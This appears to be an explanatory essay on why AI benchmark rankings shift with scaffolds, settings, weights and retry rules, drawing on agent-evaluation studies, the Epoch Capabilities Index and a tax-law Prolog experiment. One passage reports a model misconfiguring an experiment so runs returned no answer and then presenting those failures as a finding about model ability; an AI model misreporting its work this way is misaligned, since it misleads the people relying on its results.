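In a second run with the tool-calling scaffold, under identical conditions, Sonnet solved 13 tasks instead of 11. That difference is larger than the leads that make up the apparent reversal. A lead of one task in 15 is 6.7 percentage points, which, by the formula for independent samples, would be statistically significant only if it held over roughly 400 tasks. Even GPT-4o's drop from 10 tasks to 6 is not significant. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as rough estimates. The table is consistent with the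 scaffold having a large effect on the ranking or none at all.

### How closely two scaffolds agree

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, had far more data. They analyzed nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. For each benchmark, they estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the order of the models, a quantity they call inter-scaffold reliability. In simplified notation:

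```
agreement = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + S + E/n)
```

Each capital letter is a variance, and n is the number of tasks:

- **M** measures the lasting differences between models.
- **T** measures how much better some models are at particular tasks.
- **S** measures how much better some models work with particular scaffolds.
- **E** measures the remaining variation, including chance.

The result is the expected correlation between the models' scores with two scaffolds that run the same tasks. A scaffold that helps every model equally does not lower this correlation, because it does not change the models' ranking.

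Suppose M is 3, S and T are 1, and E is 3.3. With 50 tasks, the agreement is 0.74. With unlimited tasks, the terms divided by n disappear but S remains, so the agreement rises only to 0.75. If S were 3, the agreement would never exceed 0.5.

The estimated correlations for the nine benchmarks range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, where agents use websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where they reproduce the results of scientific papers. If the scores follow a normal distribution, changing the scaffold would reverse the order of about 45% of model pairs on Online-Mind2Web and 18% on CORE-Bench Hard. The correlation between direct reasoning and Prolog on the tax cases is about 0.45, which falls between these two values. By that measure, adding a solver changes a ranking no more than changing the scaffold can, although the solver and scaffold figures are different kinds of correlation.

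The estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. Two scaffolds might therefore agree hardly at all or moderately well on Online-Mind2Web. The two benchmarks probably do differ, since their intervals do not overlap, but comparing the two most extreme of nine benchmarks tends to exaggerate the difference.

The intervals are wide mainly because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds, and many models ran with just one. Ten of the 13 models on Online-Mind2Web ran with both, but only one of 13 did on USACO, a set of programming-contest problems. Checking whether two scaffolds rank models in the same order requires more than one model run with both, so the USACO estimate depends heavily on statistical assumptions.

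Benchmark rankings are more reliable for an office that plans to buy a complete agent, including its scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found that each benchmark ranks fixed combinations of model and scaffold very consistently, with reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 on a similar scale. A model that works unusually well with its scaffold deserves its higher rank for this buyer, but that advantage introduces error when ranking models for use with other software.

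### Evidence that the order holds

Using much of the same data, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reaches the more reassuring conclusion that changing the scaffold makes scores hard to predict but leaves rankings fairly stable. The paper aims to shorten eight expensive benchmarks without changing their rankings. One method keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish one agent from another.

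To test this on unfamiliar scaffolds, Ndzomga excluded all the agents that used one scaffold and chose the tasks from the results of the others. He checked whether the short test ranked the excluded agents in the same order as the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.92, and about 90% of pairs were in the right order. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less accurate.

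This is good evidence that the same tasks can rank agents built on different scaffolds. However, each agent keeps its own scaffold in both rankings, and the tasks in the short test are also part of the full benchmark. The test therefore does not show whether model A would still beat model B if both moved to a different scaffold. For Online-Mind2Web, the short test reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.91, while Hardy and colleagues estimated an agreement of only 0.151 between scaffolds.

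There is still a sense in which both conclusions can hold for models. A correlation taken over a wide field depends largely on pairs that are far apart, and those change places much less often than close rivals do. This table applies the earlier swap-probability formula to the two benchmarks, with leads measured in standard deviations of the models' scores:

| Lead with the first scaffold | Chance of a swap, CORE-Bench Hard | Chance of a swap, Online-Mind2Web |
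|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 50% |
| 1 | 12% | 46% |
| 2 | 1% | 41% |

On CORE-Bench Hard, testing with one scaffold is enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank two models with similar scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* similarly advises that a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, even though the scaffold affects overall performance more than any other single factor.

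SWE-bench shows the same contrast for complete agents. Among the top thirty entries on the 500-issue version, Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between any two adjacent entries in the ranking. On a larger version with 2,294 issues, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of the 23 adjacent pairs differed significantly. The wider range of scores and the larger number of issues both made entries on that version easier to tell apart.

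Online-Mind2Web is the exception. If its estimate of 0.151 is right, even a lead of two standard deviations has a 41% chance of disappearing with another scaffold. At 0.577, the top of the interval, the chance is about 16%. Running the same models with several more scaffolds would narrow that range, but running more tasks would hardly help.

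## What a single score can say about a model

A claim that one model is better than another may refer to one fixed setting, an average over several settings, or each model in its best setting. The relevant comparison depends on who is choosing the model. If the tax office in Dana's town already runs a Prolog system, it needs to know how the models compare when used with that system. An average is more useful to a national agency that recommends one model to hundreds of offices with different software. An office that can build its system around whichever model it buys should compare the models, each in its best setting.

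In the tax experiment, each of the three fixed settings had its own winner: GPT-5 for direct reasoning, o3 for zero-shot translation and GPT-4.1 for few-shot translation. The same scores give the averages and the bests, in cases solved out of 100:

| | Average of the three settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.7 | 86 (few-shot) |
| o3 | 70.7 | 81 (few-shot) |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 87 (few-shot) |
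| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.7 | 74 (direct) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.0 | 78 (few-shot) |

GPT-5 has the highest average score and GPT-4.1 the highest single score, but neither lead is secure. GPT-5 leads o3 by one point on average, with a standard error of about 3.6 points, and GPT-4.1's best score is only one case above GPT-5's. The two DeepSeek models differ more clearly on average, where R1 leads V3 by 14 points (z = 3.9). V3's best score is four cases above R1's, but that difference could easily be chance. The agency should therefore prefer R1 to V3, but these results give an office that can choose its own set-up no reason to prefer either model.

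Comparing models by their best scores favors those tested in more settings. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a problem in each of five settings. With 100 problems, each score has a standard error of 4 points, and the highest of five independent scores would average nearly 85%. In a fair comparison, testers try every model in the same number of settings, choose each model's best setting on one set of problems, and score it on another.

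### When the weights do not matter

An average needs weights, and equal weights are as much a choice as any others. If w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and w<sub>3</sub> are the shares of offices that use direct reasoning, zero-shot translation and few-shot translation, GPT-5's average lead over o3 is:

```
lead = 20·w1 − 22·w2 + 5·w3
```

With equal shares, GPT-5 leads by one point. If half the offices use direct reasoning and half use zero-shot translation, o3 leads by one point. GPT-4.1 comes first only if few-shot translation accounts for more than 93% of the total.

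One model dominates another if it scores at least as high in every setting and higher in at least one. Every term in its lead is then zero or positive, so no choice of weights can put it behind, and its best score cannot be lower either. This holds for four of the ten pairs in the tax table. GPT-5 dominates both DeepSeek models, and o3 and GPT-4.1 each dominate V3. One case in the few-shot setting keeps GPT-5 from dominating GPT-4.1. It does dominate GPT-4.1 by break-even price, because its errors cost less in all three settings, but the cost estimates are very rough.

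A model can also appear dominant by chance. GPT-5 beat R1 by only two cases in direct reasoning, so it could lose that lead on a new set of cases. Dominance also applies only to the settings tested.

### One scale for every model

Most published rankings combine scores across benchmarks, not across settings. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, is one of the more careful ones. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Schools use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different exams.

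Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. If C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, then:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))
```

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

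| Model's index value | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The numbers on Epoch AI's capability scale are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. To be included, a model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near zero or 100% are poor measures of its capability.

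Because the slope is always positive, the formula predicts that a model with a higher index value will beat one with a lower value on every benchmark, though the margin varies. Compression fits this formula, but reversals can only count as noise. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 150.0 and o3 at 147.1. On a benchmark of medium difficulty with either of the slopes above, that difference would put GPT-5 about 6 to 15 points ahead. With zero-shot Prolog on the tax cases, GPT-5 scored 22 points below o3.

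The index also does not distinguish between reasoning-effort settings. GPT-5.5 has the same value, 158.63, in the rows for low and very high effort, because Epoch AI publishes one value per model, based on its best score on each benchmark. Since the index combines these best scores, it does not correspond to any single setting that a buyer could choose.

Epoch AI acknowledges that describing capability with a single number is "over-simplified". In its *FAQ*, it compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very good in its own field. Developers can also inflate a model's score by training it to do well on particular benchmarks.

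Separate scores for single fields recover some of what the index discards. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how this works: the benchmarks keep their difficulties and slopes, and the method estimates a model's capability again from the benchmarks in one field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these values for two models from autumn 2026:

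| | All benchmarks | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. The two models change order between the columns, but the leads are small. Near the middle of a benchmark's range, one index point equals about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI, so a three-point lead on the index equals somewhere between 6 and 16 percentage points. Without an interval for each gap, it is hard to tell whether the reversal is real.

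The index is most useful for comparing models that are far apart, such as GPT-4o at 129 and GPT-5.5 at 159. A buyer who has no test of their own could reasonably start from a difference that large. But even a large difference can disappear in some settings. GPT-4o is about 20 index points below GPT-5.1, yet the two solved almost the same share of tax cases when each model wrote only the facts and the Prolog program already contained the law.

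### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

In November 2026, the successors of those two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were roughly level at the top of the index. Epoch AI had also given them the kind of work its own staff do and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

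*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the grading in an earlier round. A model's score was the percentage of rubric items that its output satisfied. The rubric items were the points on which a manager would judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that the office could hand the task over to the model, while work that scored 65% would still go back for revision. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgment.

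In comparisons of solvers, abstentions caused by the set-up are sometimes mistaken for errors caused by the models. In one example, GPT-6 Astra made this mistake when asked to run a small experiment on other language models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Benchmarks that software can grade rarely penalize a mistake like this, which may be why the index and the hand grading disagree, though the disagreement may also be due to chance. The October round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the November round also had 11, a 17-point gap would be statistically significant only if the difference between the two models had a standard deviation below about 25 points across tasks. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%.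 If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points on this work from one version to the next, while OpenAI's did not improve.

A different mix of tasks produces yet another order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206 tasks, even though they found it bad at software engineering. They chose eleven fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out industries such as real estate. That choice works like the weights in the tax example, and a tax office would choose a different mix.

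### Letting the model choose its route

One objection to these comparisons is that they force each model either to reason directly or to write code. A tester could instead give every model an interpreter, let it choose when to write code, and report the result as the model's score. Many people now use models this way, so this score is often more relevant than a score from either forced method.

GPT-4 would have solved 88% of the logic problems in FOLIO if it had always chosen correctly between chain of thought and the theorem prover, compared with 75% using chain of thought alone. But the choice matters only on the 53 problems that just one method solved. Chain of thought solved 29 of those, so the model would have to choose correctly on more than 29 to beat it, and choosing at random would be correct on slightly fewer, about half of the 53.

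A score with free choice therefore depends on how well a model chooses as well as on how well it reasons and writes programs. In this invented example, A always answers in text and B always writes code:

| | Text only | Code only | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Model B | 50 | 80 | 80 |

A dominates B on the two forced routes and still loses by 20 points when both models choose for themselves.

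Research on earlier models suggests that they often chose badly between writing code and reasoning in text. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Yongchao Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, ICLR 2025) tested seven ways of guiding this choice, using six models and 14 tasks. No method was best in every case. In some cases, a larger model did worse than a smaller one because it reasoned in text more often. Writing code was not always better, even for tasks that a program could solve.

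The follow-up, *CodeSteer* (ICML 2025), trained a small Llama model to tell a larger model when to use code or text, and to check the results over several rounds. On 37 symbolic tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average from 53.3 to 86.4, above o1 at 82.7 and DeepSeek-R1 at 76.8. The comparison is uneven, because o1 and R1 worked without this guidance and the small model had trained on 28 of the 37 tasks. Still, GPT-4o's 33-point gain means that its unguided score greatly understated what it could do with code.

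*Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, October 2025) describes a method that estimates, for each problem, whether the model is more likely to succeed by answering directly or by writing a program. If it chooses a program, it checks the program for faults, such as an answer written straight into the code, and has the model revise it. Over 30 benchmarks and three models, the method improved on chain of thought by up to 9.4 points and on Program of Thoughts by up to 8.6. These gains are in the harmonic mean of the scores, which gives low scores extra weight. The harmonic mean of 20 and 80 is 32, while their ordinary average is 50. A method that avoids very bad results on a few benchmarks therefore gains more by this measure than by an ordinary average.

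Current models have had far more training in using tools and probably choose better than GPT-4o did, but their scores still depend on the software around them. The news site EconoTimes (2026) describes an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, a test built around unfamiliar puzzles. The organization that runs the test recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with an alternative called a Provider Adapter. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure, but only the 62.7% is comparable with another model's result from the standard software.

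A model's score when it can choose between direct reasoning and code is worth reporting alongside its scores when it must use one or the other. If testers also record how often each model chose code, readers can see whether a low score came from writing weak programs or from not writing any.

### Why safety tests look for the best performance

Developers and governments also test whether models could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Testers try to measure each model's best performance, because someone who wants to misuse a model can try different prompts, tools and scaffolds and keep whatever works. A high score is good evidence that the model has the ability, but a model with the ability can still score low if the testers used a poor set-up.

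*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) measured how far a score can fall short for this reason. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from the two easier levels, with three attempts at each. One scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. Another has the model write a complete plan before acting. The third divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model.

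On the harder of the two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs stopped by a software defect, most of which used the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong reduces the difference to 14 points. Excluding them assumes they would have gone as well as the others, while counting them as wrong assumes they would all have failed, so the true difference is probably between 14 and 28 points. On the easier level, counting the stopped runs as wrong reduces the difference from 13 points to 3.

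Some of the gap may come from tools, because ReAct had a web browser while the other scaffolds had a search function. Reasoning mode was also off for every model. The smallest gap on the harder level, 6 points for GPT-5.5, is weak evidence of any effect, because the difference between the highest and lowest of three scores is never negative.

The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder level, Opus gained more from the planning scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did, once the interrupted runs were left out. Evaluators therefore cannot count on the scaffold mattering less as models improve. However, Starace cites a much bigger study of safety benchmarks, with 62,808 results, in which the scaffold made little difference once the question format was the same.

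Suppose a government treats a model as dangerous if it can solve half of a set of hacking problems. A result of 35% with a single scaffold would not be reassuring if another scaffold could add 14 to 28 points. The evaluators could try more scaffolds, or lower the threshold to allow for what they may have missed. METR treats its published Time Horizons results as lower bounds. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested, and less on the rest. This uneven effort is acceptable for lower bounds but makes the models harder to rank.

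The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) similarly asks developers to reduce the risk of underestimating a model by adjusting the computing time, scaffold and tools, and by training the model further where that helps. Their effort should at least match what realistic attackers could manage. This standard limits the search for a model's best score, which could otherwise continue indefinitely.

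Attackers can also try repeatedly, and a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. The real chance would usually be lower, because repeated attempts at the same problem are rarely independent. Repeated attempts matter most when the attacker can easily recognize a success, as with a password that works.

### A table that keeps the settings apart

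The rule for counting attempts can change a ranking without any change to the prompt or the tools. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks every time and never solves the rest, while model B has a 75% chance on each task. These are the percentages each would score over four attempts:

| | One attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
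| Model B | 75 | 99.6 | 31.6 |

B is the better choice if someone can check the answers and keep a correct one. If nobody checks, an office may prefer A, provided it knows which tasks A can do. Mercor (2026), which supplies AI training data, found a similar difference on APEX-Agents 1.1, its test of professional work. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of any model, 56.3%, when all four runs had to succeed. When one success was enough, it scored lower than other models with similar overall performance.

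A useful report would have a row for each setting, including its retry rule, and would count abstentions separately from wrong answers. It would also give an interval for the gap between the models, because separate intervals for each model are harder to use. For example, Epoch AI's table lists an interval of about 156 to 166 for GPT-5.5 and about 154 to 164 for GPT-5.4. The models could still differ despite this overlap, because an error in the scale would probably move both values in the same direction.

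Here is such a table for GPT-5 and o3 on the 100 tax cases, with 95% intervals from the formula for independent samples:

| Setting | GPT-5: right / wrong / no answer | o3: right / wrong / no answer | GPT-5's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning, one attempt | 76 / 24 / 0 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 20 (7 to 33) |
| Zero-shot Prolog, one attempt | 53 / 13 / 34 | 75 / 15 / 10 | −22 (−35 to −9) |
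| Zero-shot Prolog, retries with error messages | not tested | not tested | unknown |

The two intervals lie entirely on opposite sides of zero, which shows the reversal. The last row shows that the test with retries is missing.

A note under the table should give the exact model versions, the prompt and examples, the reasoning effort, the token budget, the time limit for programs (ten seconds here) and the rule for accepting an answer. Publishing the result for every case as well would let readers run a paired test, which usually narrows the intervals, and apply their own weights or penalty for a wrong answer.
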